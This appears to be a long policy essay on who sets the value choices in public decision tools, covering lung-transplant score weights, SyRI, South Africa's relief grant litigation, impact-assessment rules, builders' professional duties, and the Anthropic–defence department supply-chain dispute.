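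On 20 November the board approved the increase to 15% by 30 votes to 2. It used an emergency power in its management policies that allows a change to take effect before public comment. The resolution required comment to begin within six months of the change taking effect, and the change would expire after twelve months unless the board adopted, amended or replaced it (OPTN, 2025).

Responsibility for the decision is less clear than the vote suggests. Neither Lynch's memo nor the minutes of the two November votes contains an order from HRSA to raise the weight to 15%. The number came from the committee's second vote, and the board chose to use it. But HRSA had identified the problem, supplied the data and required a plan for lungs before work on other organs could resume. The directors discussed how their decision would affect that work. In February 2026, the executive committee's minutes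 described the emergency action as a response to an HRSA directive (OPTN, 2026). The board and HRSA can therefore each attribute the decision to the other, HRSA by citing the 30 votes.

### A pair of candidates who change places

Suppose a donor's lungs would suit two patients, Ruth and Sam. Ruth is more likely to die within a year without a transplant and is a little harder to match. Sam's hospital is much nearer to the donor, so he gets nine-tenths of the available points for placement efficiency and she gets half. The numbers are invented, but the weights are real.

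| | Ruth, before | Sam, before | Ruth, after | Sam, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urgency | 9.0 | 5.4 | 8.5 | 5.1 |
| Survival after transplant | 18.0 | 18.0 | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| Difficulty of matching | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.85 |
| Placement efficiency | 5.0 | 9.0 | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| Total | 33.8 | 33.3 | 34.7 | 36.45 |

The new weights give Sam the first offer, which would have gone to Ruth under the old ones, although neither patient's health has changed.

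The effect on the ranking is larger than a rise from 10% to 15% suggests, because the other parts of the score shrank at the same time. Let M be a candidate's points from everything except distance, measured under the old weights, and let e be the share of the efficiency points that the candidate gets, from 0 to 1. Then

old score = M + 10e,

new score = (85/90) × M + 15e.

Dividing every new score by 85/90 leaves the order of candidates unchanged and gives M + 15.9e. Being near the donor therefore counts for about 59% more than before, relative to everything else. Sam's advantage of 0.4 in e used to make up for a deficit of 4 points in M and now makes up for 6.4. He trails Ruth by 4.5 points in M, so he now ranks ahead of her. If Ruth's hospital were more than 400 nautical miles away, the new distance scale would put her further behind.

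The board also chose to cut the other weights in proportion. This keeps the order of any two candidates who get the same share of the distance points, so it preserved the balance that the earlier process had struck between urgency, survival and the other factors. The board could instead have taken all five points from expected survival, for example, and left blood type, height and childhood alone. The committee's concern for short patients and children suggests that some of its members might have preferred that, but the November simulations tested only proportional cuts.

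### Shorter journeys and possible deaths

The expected benefits were modest. According to the simulations, the 15% weight and the new scale would shorten the median journey by about 100 nautical miles. The number of different transplant hospitals among the first 25 places on a typical list would fall from 16 to 14, which should mean fewer calls and flights to arrange. OPTN acknowledges in its proposal that the change will not completely solve the problem of out-of-sequence allocation.

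One committee member doubted that distance was the main cause of delay. After the first hour, a hospital gets 30 minutes to decide for each candidate, so working through 20 candidates can take 11 hours wherever their hospitals are. If organisations skip people because time is short, collecting answers faster would help more than moving nearby patients up the list. The vice chair thought long lists with many hospitals did tempt organisations to take short cuts. The regional pattern in HRSA's data fits that view, though both explanations may be true.

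With the chosen weight and scale, the simulations showed a slight increase in deaths on the waiting list, too small to distinguish from chance. The combination spared children and candidates with blood type O most of the harm that other versions might have caused, though short candidates, many of them women, remained at risk. The Lung Transplant Foundation and other patient groups have written that the modelling suggests more deaths among high-risk patients. They describe the direction of the change fairly but leave out how uncertain its size is.

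The uncertainty should not have reassured the board much either. A representative of the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which analyses OPTN's data, told the committee that deaths on the list are so rare that a real increase would be hard to detect. A count of deaths would also miss anyone who survived a longer wait but reached transplant in much worse condition. HRSA expected to have data on the policy's effect after about two months. If so, the board could see compliance improve well before it could see any deaths the change had caused, and might declare success too early.

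The weakest part of the case for acting was its timing. By the November meeting, HRSA's figures showed that out-of-sequence allocation was falling across all organs, especially lungs, to near its pre-2023 level. Some directors worried that organisations were behaving better only because HRSA was watching them. That was reasonable, but the obvious way to test it was to keep monitoring for another three to six months, as several committee members wanted. Acting while the rate was already falling also made the change harder to evaluate, since any later improvement might have happened anyway.

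HRSA's representative also said the change was urgent because out-of-sequence allocation exposed OPTN to lawsuits and diverted money from patients. The committee's patient representative asked instead for a monitoring period before any permanent change. Both were worried about real risks, but people like Ruth bear the risk of a longer wait.

### Comment after the decision

The new weights took effect in May 2026, more than five months after the emergency vote. Before then, on 24 February, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) wrote to HRSA and OPTN with the support of 17 other patient groups. It asked when the public could comment, when the change would begin, and why the board had not followed its experts and was acting on a problem that seemed to have largely resolved itself. The foundation said in an update that it received an acknowledgement but no answer. In April it resubmitted the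 letter through a formal procedure for critical comments, under which the health secretary may reject a complaint or direct OPTN to revise its policy.

PF Warriors, a group for people with lung scarring, later asked how a change that took months to introduce could have been an emergency. OPTN notified its members on 7 May, 168 days after the vote. The public comment period lasted 44 days, from 20 May to 3 July (OPTN, 2026), so the board could have held the whole consultation first and still had four months to read the comments and prepare the software.

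Most of the comments opposed the change. Their number is weak evidence of how many patients had formed their own view, because many people pasted in a template letter from the Lung Transplant Foundation's campaign page, *Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation* (2026). Shortly before the deadline, the foundation had counted nearly 350 submissions through its platform and hoped for 500. It had also worked with the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation, which argued that OPTN had not shown that there was a serious problem or that the change would fix it.

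Other comments contained information that would have helped the board in November. The network for Hermansky-Pudlak syndrome, a rare disease that can destroy the lungs, explained that the disease also causes severe bleeding. Patients often need transfusions, which can leave them with antibodies that rule out many donors. They therefore need lungs from a wide area, and the new weights count against them twice, by reducing the points for antibodies and giving more weight to distance. Vikram Pattanayak, who directs a tissue-matching laboratory, noted that none of the modelling he had seen covered patients with many antibodies. The board voted without a simulation of this group, which might have shown little harm.

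Some procurement organisations had reservations about the change, although it was supposed to make their work easier. Infinite Legacy wrote that urgency should not be sacrificed for efficiency, and blamed some out-of-sequence allocation on hospitals that decline an organ at the last moment. LifeLink of Florida accepted the board's right to decide but asked it to explain why it had departed from the committee's advice. Darren Lahrman, who signed LifeLink's letter, is also listed among the board's directors.

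At a meeting on 5 June, a director complained that no new comments had appeared on the public web page since 22 May, according to OPTN (2026). HRSA's representative found a fault in the page and asked contractors to fix it. Another director asked for public figures on out-of-sequence allocation for each organ, which would help people judge the lung change. HRSA was still working on them a month after the new weights took effect.

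The board did not immediately make the change permanent after public comment closed, and its agenda for 20 August lists no vote on the lung score (OPTN, 2026). Directors were due to discuss a new policy on organ offers, meant to address out-of-sequence allocation more directly, before deciding whether to release it for public comment in September. The board planned to consult on that policy before adopting it, whereas the emergency change to the lung score took effect when members were notified. That change is limited to twelve months from the notice and expires in May 2027 unless the board acts before then.

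### Custom and rule

The same network produced both scores, and patients had much the same formal powers in both cases. The committee and the board were willing to wait for agreement on the kidney score, but a new board under pressure from HRSA was unwilling to wait on the lung score, and patients had no way to make it. The Lung Transplant Foundation calls the missing consultation "customary", which accurately describes much of what patients lost: the long modelling, the deference to the organ committee and the expectation that weights chosen over two years would not change in five weeks. The Final Rule does require a chance to comment on proposed policies, but the board's own emergency policy let it postpone that chance, and the board itself decided that there was an emergency.

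The written conditions on the emergency power constrained the board. Minutes from February 2026 record that public comment would follow within six months "as required" (OPTN 2026), and it opened exactly six months after the vote. The expiry date is more useful to patients than the consultation, because it requires the change's supporters to win a second vote, after a year in which to produce evidence. With consultation alone, opponents would have to persuade the board to undo something that hospitals had already adapted to.

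Patients might therefore gain more from a few further conditions of this kind than from another survey of their values. The board could be required to state what makes a case an emergency, publish simulations of the effects on the groups most likely to lose, and answer the organ committee's advice in writing before it votes. These requirements would not have stopped 30 determined directors, but they would have made them explain in November why the change could not wait, given that the trend was already improving and OPTN would need until May to introduce it.

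A veto for the Lung Committee would be harder to defend. Most of its members are transplant professionals, who agreed with patients this time but may not next time. In the kidney case, a similar committee proposed LYFT, and patients needed someone who could refuse it. As in Amsterdam, a veto would also favour existing practice, and the 2023 weights still left patients with blood type O worse off than others.

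## Rights and courts as limits on both sides

Rights can rule out a choice altogether, whereas the conditions on OPTN's emergency power govern how a board makes one. If a constitution forbids a welfare office to investigate people because of their religion, the office may not do so even if the legislature, the wider public and most claimants want it to.

One reason for such limits is that voting is a fair way to settle disagreements among equals, so a majority cannot fairly use it to treat some people as less than equal. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin added another in the 1970s. A taxpayer might vote for a threshold of 0.2 to protect the fund, which is an interest of their own. Another might vote for it because most claimants are immigrants. That voter wants other people to do badly, and counting that wish gives immigrants' interests less than their due. Because the two votes look the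 same on a ballot, Dworkin thought that rights should rule out in advance the decisions most likely to rest on such wishes.

### Whom a car should spare

The Moral Machine, a website that asked people whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill, collected some wishes of this sort. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Each accident would kill one of two groups, which could differ in number, age, sex, fitness, social status and whether they were crossing legally, among other things. Participants strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. When the groups differed in age, participants spared the younger one about three times in four. They had weaker preferences for sparing women over men and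 executives over homeless people.

Germany restricts how self-driving cars may choose between people in an unavoidable accident. The state has to decide what the cars' software may do, even though they are not a public body's decision tool. In 2016 the transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, which published 20 rules in June 2017. Rule 9 covers unavoidable accidents. As iMOVE Australia summarises it, the rule forbids any distinction based on personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save more. According to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*, a former constitutional judge led the commission, and in August 2017 the government adopted a plan to implement its rules. Parliament added a similar ban on distinctions based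 on personal features to the road traffic law in 2021.

Awad and colleagues think policymakers need to know what the public prefers, though they need not follow it. Their reasons are that people may refuse to buy cars whose ethical rules they reject, and that a government that gives children no priority will face a backlash when a car kills one. These reasons concern whether the public will accept a rule, and acceptance does not make a rule legitimate. They still carry some weight, since people will die unnecessarily if safer cars stay unsold.

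The survey is also a poor guide to what the public would accept. Its participants volunteered, knew for certain who would live and who would die, and had to choose between two groups. In a reply published in 2020, the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray also let people choose to treat both groups equally, and most people wanted cars to do that. Part of the conflict between the public and the German commission may therefore have come from the survey's forced choice.

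The preference for executives shows why a government should sometimes ignore even a genuine majority. Awad and colleagues found that participants favoured people of high status more strongly in countries with greater economic inequality. A car built to match local opinion would further disadvantage the people who are already most disadvantaged.

Age is a harder case because a right against age distinctions cannot apply to every tool in the same form, and someone has to decide where it applies. The American lung score favours patients under 18, and few people take this as an insult to adults. Yet the kidney committee dropped its plan to match donors and patients by age after a warning about age discrimination. The German rule is easier to defend for cars than it would be for organs. A car can be programmed to choose by the number of people in its path, and would often have to guess their ages,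 whereas doctors know their patients' ages and have to rank them.

### SyRI and the right to private life

The Netherlands used a system called SyRI (system risk indication) to find people who might be committing benefit fraud or tax fraud or breaking labour law. A law in force from 2014 let public bodies, such as a city and the tax authority, ask the social affairs minister to run it on their combined records, which could come from 17 categories, including work, housing, property and benefits. A processing agency replaced names with codes and linked the files. The model then gave people points for each risk indicator they matched and flagged anyone above a threshold. After analysts had checked the flagged cases, the minister sent the public bodies a risk report on each person who seemed worth investigating. The minister could keep the report for two years without telling the person it existed,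 although people could ask to see what the register held on them.

Several civil society groups sued the state, relying mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. A government may interfere with this right only if the law allows it and the interference is "necessary in a democratic society" for one of the article's listed aims, such as the country's economic wellbeing. To be necessary, the interference must meet a pressing social need and strike a fair balance between the good it does and the intrusion it causes.

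The state won on the first part. The Hague District Court (2020) accepted that fraud weakens support for social security, and that welfare fraud alone cost between half a billion and a billion euros. It left the legislature some room for judgement and did not ask for proof that SyRI worked, although the claimants argued that its projects had achieved nothing. A commentary by OpenGlobalRights calls this part of the ruling somewhat disappointing. But if courts demanded proof of success beforehand, any government would find it hard to try something new.

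The state failed the fair balance test largely because it kept SyRI's workings secret. It refused to disclose the model, its indicators or the data used in a given project, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. It told the judges that SyRI was a simple decision tree, not a self-learning system, but they said they could not check this. Someone named in a risk report could not contest it without knowing what had raised the score. People outside the government also could not test whether the model singled out poor people or immigrants, a greater concern because the state had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts.

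The state disclosed that an indicator earned more points the less likely it was to occur, so outsiders needed to check whether the points also reflected how much the indicator raised the odds of fraud. Suppose that 1% of both honest and dishonest households rent several garages, while 20% of honest households and 60% of dishonest ones have conflicting addresses on file. Renting several garages would then be no evidence of fraud, while conflicting addresses would triple the odds of it. A model that scored rarity alone would still give more points for the garages. The state said that the points also depended on other things, so its model may have been sound, but the judges could not verify this.

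The court declared that the provisions on SyRI had no binding effect for the successful claimants and the people they represented. It did not forbid risk scoring, and it left in place a separate provision that lets agencies share data to fight fraud. It objected to secrecy that was not offset by other safeguards, such as an independent review before each project, but it did not hold that every model must be public. A government could try to meet that objection by showing its model to an independent body. Amsterdam had begun designing Smart Check the year before and continued after the ruling.

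The case also shows that a body with a recognised role in consultation may be unable to sue. The National Client Participation Council has the statutory task of representing benefit claimants to the government. The judges agreed that it had an interest in the case but dismissed its claims, because it was not a legal person and no law gave it the capacity to sue. They also dismissed the claims of two individuals, who had not shown that SyRI was likely to have processed their data. Few people could have shown this, since the government did not have to tell them when it used their data. General human rights and privacy groups had to win the case on behalf of the people affected.

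### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month to adults aged 18 to 59 who have too little to live on. That is less than half the 2023 food poverty line of R760. The government introduced the grant in 2020, during the pandemic, and about 8.5 million people were receiving it in August 2026.

Software does most of the checking. A person applies online, and the social security agency, SASSA, checks the application against government databases, including those on tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, for signs of another source of income. It also asks the banks how much money came into the applicant's account that month. If the total is above R624, the applicant gets nothing for the month. If the banks' figure conflicts with the databases, SASSA uses the banks' figure. Applicants can appeal online, but under the rules challenged in court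 they could not submit new evidence.

The definition of income is the value choice with the largest effect. Suppose a woman with no earnings receives R700 from her sister to buy a school uniform for the sister's child. The bank check counts this as income, and she loses the grant. If the sister is also poor and received the R700 from a brother, the same money could disqualify both women.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, which organises working-class communities, challenged the rules. Section 27 of the constitution gives people who cannot support themselves a right to social assistance, which the state must realise progressively, by reasonable measures and within its available resources. In the High Court of South Africa's *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), Judge Leonard Twala agreed that a system handling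 so much public money needs safeguards against fraud, but found that these safeguards were excluding people who qualified, in order to save money. The government estimated that more than 18.3 million people had incomes low enough for the grant, but it had budgeted for 10.5 million.

Both sides accepted that the databases were often out of date, but disagreed about who should correct them. The number of people excluded by the errors is less certain. The applicants cited a 2021 research report suggesting that the system was wrongly rejecting about 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or 35%. Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, reports their later figures of a 33% database error rate and a 99% rejection rate for appeals. The appeal rejection rate is weak evidence of how many refusals were right, because if applicants cannot submit new evidence, whoever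 hears the appeal sees the same faulty record.

The order struck down the online-only rule, the database and bank checks, the ban on new evidence, and a clause that let payments stop when the year's budget ran out. It defined income as money received regularly from work, business or investments, so the R700 for the uniform would no longer count. It also declared the R624 threshold and the R370 grant invalid because inflation had eroded their value. The judge declined to set new amounts and gave the social development minister four months to produce a plan for raising both. The judge sided with the government on one point, finding nothing wrong with asking applicants how they supported themselves.

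The same judge gave the government leave to appeal in March 2025, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, reports the arguments. The Treasury's lawyer said that the applicants' demands could cost between R93 billion and R139 billion a year, and that the High Court had directed government spending without properly weighing the evidence on what the country could afford. SASSA's lawyer said that processing about 15 million people by hand would cause "administrative paralysis". Jason Brickhill, for the applicants, replied that the Treasury had presented the highest possible costs, and that the R20 increase of 2024 had cost about R2 billion, less than 1% of spending on social grants. One judge asked why people who could not afford a phone should have to apply online.

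The order allowing applications in person is the easiest part of the ruling to defend, because other grants already allow them. The government has a better case on the checks, because without the databases and the banks, the rules leave SASSA with only a questionnaire and the applicant's own declaration, which give little protection against fraud. Those who brought the case had suggested a milder alternative for the bank checks. SASSA would report to the court on how it was correcting specific faults, such as counting money twice, and would ignore the banks' results until it had done so. That would have protected honest grant applicants and still allowed SASSA to use a better tool later.

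Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the appeal court had still not ruled by 25 November 2026. The grant was still R370. The social development department had a permanent income support policy ready for the cabinet, but the Treasury insisted that it wait for the judgment. Claimants went to court to get more support, and their case has given the government a reason to postpone a decision on permanent support.

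### Duties before a tool goes into use

Claimants would gain more from rules that apply before a tool does any harm. The EU, Canada and the United States have all adopted such rules.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned some forms of social scoring, such as penalising people in one area of life for unrelated behaviour in another, and predicting from profiling alone that a person will commit a crime. The act also requires a fundamental rights impact assessment for most systems it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. Before first using such a system, the public body must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, how they can complain and how people will oversee the system. It must send the results to a supervisory authority but does not need that authority's approval. The act's preamble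 suggests involving representatives of the affected groups, but the article on these assessments does not require it. The assessment requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments, but not provinces or cities. A department must complete an algorithmic impact assessment and publish the results before it uses a tool. Its answers place the tool on one of four levels, and higher levels bring stricter duties, such as outside review and more human involvement. The department must state whether it has consulted people outside government, but it can answer no and continue. The Treasury Board amended the directive in June 2025 and kept this basic design.

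In March 2024 the White House budget office told federal agencies to consult affected communities about tools that could affect people's rights, and to notify people when such a tool contributed to a decision against them. An April 2025 memorandum replaced that guidance and gave agencies a year to put its minimum practices in place. These include an impact assessment, a route of appeal, and feedback from "end users and the public" where appropriate, but no longer a duty to notify. The change from consulting affected communities to seeking feedback from end users and the public could also matter, since the end user of a fraud tool may be the caseworker who reads the score.

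| Rule | Notice to the person | Consultation of affected people | Veto |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Yes, when a high-risk system makes or assists a decision about them | Suggested | None |
| Canada's directive | Usually, with an explanation afterwards | Asked about, not required | None |
| US guidance of 2025 | Not among the minimum practices | Of end users and the public, where appropriate | None |

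In all three systems, the body that wants the tool writes the assessment. The Hague court criticised a similar arrangement in SyRI, where each agency judged whether its own data was necessary and nobody independent reviewed the whole project. Even so, a self-written assessment can help claimants later, because an office that listed the groups at risk and then ignored them will find it harder to tell a judge that it could not have known about the risk.

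### Unelected judges

Voters did not choose the judges in The Hague or Pretoria and cannot remove them. One answer to this objection is that the judges were applying limits elected politicians had accepted. Dutch governments and parliaments bound the country to the European Convention, and an elected assembly wrote South Africa's constitution. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron takes the objection further. Reasonable people disagree about what rights require, just as they disagree about thresholds, and judges who disagree also decide by majority vote. Waldron sees no reason to prefer a vote among a few judges to a vote among representatives elected by millions.

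Waldron assumes a well-functioning democracy whose legislature takes rights seriously and has debated the question. These conditions are often not met for decision tools. The Dutch parliament had considered privacy when it passed the SyRI law, but the law did not show how the model worked, so the members who voted for it had not approved the model's indicators or threshold. A court that insists on independent scrutiny in such a case helps elected politicians supervise officials. South Africa's Constitutional Court has defended lawsuits over social rights on similar grounds. In a 2009 case about water, which Judge Twala quotes, it observed that the city had to explain its policy in court, which exposed the policy's flaws and led the city to improve it.

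The objection has more force where a ruling redirects money. By the government's estimate, the narrower definition of income alone could cost up to R60 billion a year. That money would have to come from taxes, borrowing or other programmes, and the people who depend on those programmes were not in court. Judge Twala dismissed the government's figures as speculative, which was a fair criticism of the evidence, but the change could still be expensive. On the other side, the grant's recipients are poor and their cases are spread across millions of files, so they cannot easily organise as Boston's parents did against the school timetable, and a court may be the only place where the government has to answer them.

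### What a court leaves open

Courts usually act late. The Dutch state had used SyRI or its forerunners in 22 projects between 2008 and 2014, and it launched five more before the 2020 judgment. The judges refused to order the state to disclose the models from two of those projects or to destroy all the data it had collected. In South Africa, a person wrongly refused the grant every month from February 2025 to November 2026 has lost R8,140 since the High Court ruled in the applicants' favour. The order does not give such people back pay, so even a complete victory on appeal would not return the money.

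Courts also rarely choose among lawful specifications. In the welfare office, a judge could forbid the use of nationality, require an independent check of the model and give every claimant a right to reasons, and thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 might all still be lawful. The judge in the American immigration detention case could require individual decisions without choosing how much risk should justify detention.

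The South African minister would have a similar choice if the order stands. In 2023 the department considered raising the income threshold from R624 to R663, R945 or R1,417. The High Court told the minister to consider inflation, the official poverty lines and the need to include everyone who lives in poverty. These criteria count against R663, which was already below the 2023 food poverty line, but the court did not specify which of the other two to adopt, or whether #PayTheGrants should have any part in the decision.

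## What the people who build the tool should do

When neither a court nor the government has chosen between a tool's lawful settings, the builder usually does. A welfare office might order a tool that detects fraud accurately, without further instructions. An engineer then has to decide what counts as fraud, which records to trust and where to set the threshold for flagging a claim. The office pays the builder and can end the contract, while claimants may never learn who built the tool.

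The builder has its own financial interests, so it is not a neutral stand-in for either side. Suppose the contract pays £1,000 for every fraud the tool finds. In the earlier example of 1,000 applications, the builder would earn £129,000 at a threshold of 0.2, £69,000 at 0.5 and £27,000 at 0.8, and wrongful investigations would cost it nothing. A fixed fee removes that incentive, but a company that hopes to have its contract renewed still has a reason to please the office.

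### Professional codes and contracts

In the preamble to its revised code of ethics, the Association for Computing Machinery, an international society of computing professionals, calls the public good "always the primary consideration" (ACM 2018). An earlier draft had only "a primary consideration" (ACM 2017), which would have left more room for a client's wishes. The US National Society of Professional Engineers likewise tells its members to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public", but also to serve each client faithfully. If a client overrules an engineer in a way that endangers life or property, the engineer must notify the client and any other appropriate authority.

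A contract usually requires only that the builder deliver what the client specified and keep the client's information confidential. The computing code supports these duties too, since honouring commitments is one of its rules. The builder's duties to the client and to the public conflict when claimants object to a setting that the office lawfully ordered, or when the office wants the builder to keep quiet about it.

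Neither code makes clear whether "the public" means claimants or everyone. The engineers' code suits a bridge, because a collapse would help nobody and the engineer need not choose between groups. A fraud threshold, however, moves harm from one group to another. The computing code deals with this more directly. It covers everyone a system affects, directly or indirectly, including taxpayers, but gives priority to the needs of the less advantaged when groups' interests conflict. That favours claimants but doesn't determine whether an engineer should set the threshold at 0.5 or 0.8. Donald Gotterbarn, who co-chaired the society's ethics committee, says in Help Net Security's *Capturing the conscience of the computing profession* that the code is not "an algorithm for solving ethical problems". It requires engineers to speak up for claimants but doesn't authorise them to decide for claimants.

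### Carrying out the specification

A builder could make the tool as the government ordered it. As with officials who carry out a mandate they dislike, the argument is that voters can remove the government but not the engineer. A company that made its tools more lenient out of sympathy for claimants might make them stricter under its next owner, and neither change would result from an election.

But obedience is not enough, because instructions don't cover every choice builders have to make. On plausible assumptions, the mix of training cases in Amsterdam produced a tool that treated a missed error as about ten times as bad as a wrongful investigation, though nobody had ordered that. A builder may also be the only party who can see that an order will produce something the client does not want. Builders, like officials, have no duty to carry out an unlawful instruction.

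### Returning the choices to the client

The builder can list the choices that the client's instructions leave open and ask the client to make them. For the threshold, this means delivering probabilities, showing how many honest people each setting would select, stating the cost ratio it implies, and asking an official with the necessary authority to choose a setting and sign for it. The ACM code already requires much of this, since professionals must disclose a system's limitations and potential problems to the appropriate parties. This takes little work, and it creates the record that is missing when agencies make policy through procurement without realizing it.

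The builder still decides which options the official sees, and many people faced with three options take the middle one. If the builder offers thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, such an official picks 0.5, and the office wrongly investigates 31 people. If the builder instead offers 0.5, 0.2 and investigating everybody, the official picks 0.2, and the office wrongly investigates 171. Showing the results for every threshold would reduce this influence, but a real model involves far more choices than any official will read about, so the builder must still judge which ones matter.

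An official may also prefer not to choose, because critics can quote a signed decision. Even when the client is conscientious, the claimants learn nothing from the list of choices if the contract keeps it confidential. Before signing the contract, a builder who wants them to know has to ask for permission to publish the list.

### Making consultation a condition

A builder can go further and refuse to start until the client agrees to consult the people affected. The terms could require the client to hear from claimants before anyone sets a threshold, publish their advice and answer it in writing. This can also help the builder, because claimants may notice faults that would be expensive to fix later, as shoppers could have done with the food-stamp system.

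A company that wants its product accepted has a motive for participation-washing. It would be better if the builder insisted on consultation but someone else chose who takes part.

Competition limits what one company can achieve by attaching conditions to its bid. A rival that sets none may win the work, and in American sealed bidding an agency generally has to reject a bid whose conditions would change the requirements it advertised. The conditions would have more effect if many builders adopted them, or if the government wrote them into the tender. A professional society could require its members to set them, but people can build a fraud tool without belonging to one.

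### Refusing the work

Some builders will find a specification so harmful that no consultation could make it acceptable. By refusing, they avoid taking part, and if they refuse publicly, voters learn that people who understand the tool object to it. But refusing may not stop the tool from being built. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google decided not to renew a contract to analyse drone footage for the American military, and other companies took on the work. A less scrupulous replacement might also leave affected people worse off than a reluctant builder who stayed and argued. Leaving midway can also do harm if claimants' payments depend on software that only one company can maintain, so a builder who withdraws should give the client notice and a proper handover.

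Critics of refusal argue that a private company has less democratic authority than the government it overrules. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a company that becomes embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

A company that declines the work does not have a full veto, because the government can hire another company, build the tool itself or change the law. An engineer who secretly changes the tool comes much closer to a veto, because they take over the government's power rather than only withholding their labour. Suppose a sympathetic engineer is told to set the threshold at 0.2 and secretly sets it at 0.5. The change spares 140 honest applicants an investigation, but nobody can contest a change they don't know about. The same objection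 would have applied to quietly loosening England's exam model.

A builder's refusal may decide the matter in practice if no other company can do the work, or if an agency has come to depend on the builder over several years. Builders can also use the contract to restrict what the government may do with the tool. The government accepts those restrictions by signing, and it can buy elsewhere if it dislikes them. But the builder has something closer to a veto if it keeps the right to approve or forbid particular uses as they come up.

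### General-purpose models and the neutrality order

These problems change when a government buys a general-purpose AI model. The builder trains one model for millions of customers, so many of its values are in place before the government buys it. An agency might use it to summarise benefit claims one day and draft refusal letters the next, and the builder cannot know who will be affected. The builder influences use mainly through the model's training and a usage policy that defines the permitted purposes.

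In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets terms for the large language models that federal agencies buy. Under its two principles, models should answer factual questions truthfully, with any uncertainty stated, and should be ideologically neutral. The order explains neutrality as not manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). A builder may not deliberately put partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these rules and failed to correct the fault, the vendor pays for removing the model.

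The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 that gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procurement policies. Agencies must write the principles into contracts for language models. They must also obtain documents from the vendor, including its acceptable use policy and a summary of how the model works and where it falls short. The vendor must also give users a way to report answers that break the principles. Vendors do not normally have to hand over the model's weights, the numbers that training produces.

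Much of this returns the choices to the client, and a government is entitled to know what judgements it is buying. The order's definition of neutrality is harder to defend. It names the ideas of one political side as its example of dogma, which is itself a value choice, and leaves builders to guess how far the definition extends. The order seems to allow a model to compare a fraud tool's error rates by race when an official asks, but a builder might be less sure that it allows training the model to raise the subject unprompted. The reporting route is also meant for users, who are mostly officials, so it leaves out claimants whose refusal letters a model drafted.

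### Anthropic and the defence department

The order allowed exceptions for national security systems. A different dispute arose there, over permitted uses, between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the US defence department, which the administration calls the Department of War. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, since Anthropic could neither see the department's prompts nor enforce the policy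 technically.

In autumn 2025 the department asked for a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI allowed forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the department makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier, but wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience" meet the request. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, replied that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He said such decisions belonged to the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives".

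On 27 February 2026 Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The company challenged the designations in two courts, which reached different results.

| | San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
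| --- | --- | --- |
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Rita Lin | Federal appeals court, by two votes to one |
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, which concerns sabotage and subversion by an "adversary" | The broader Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
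| Result | Struck down the designation | Upheld the designation |

Judge Lin also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). She found that the department was free to choose another supplier but had gone much further. Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the department had installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are hard to inspect. A few days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to provide services. The day after the designation, the department's negotiator wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to agreement.

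The judges in Washington considered the next version of the model as well as the installed one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes their reasoning that the department cannot use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber", and that Anthropic shapes each new version through training. They read the 2018 law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law required deception and did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

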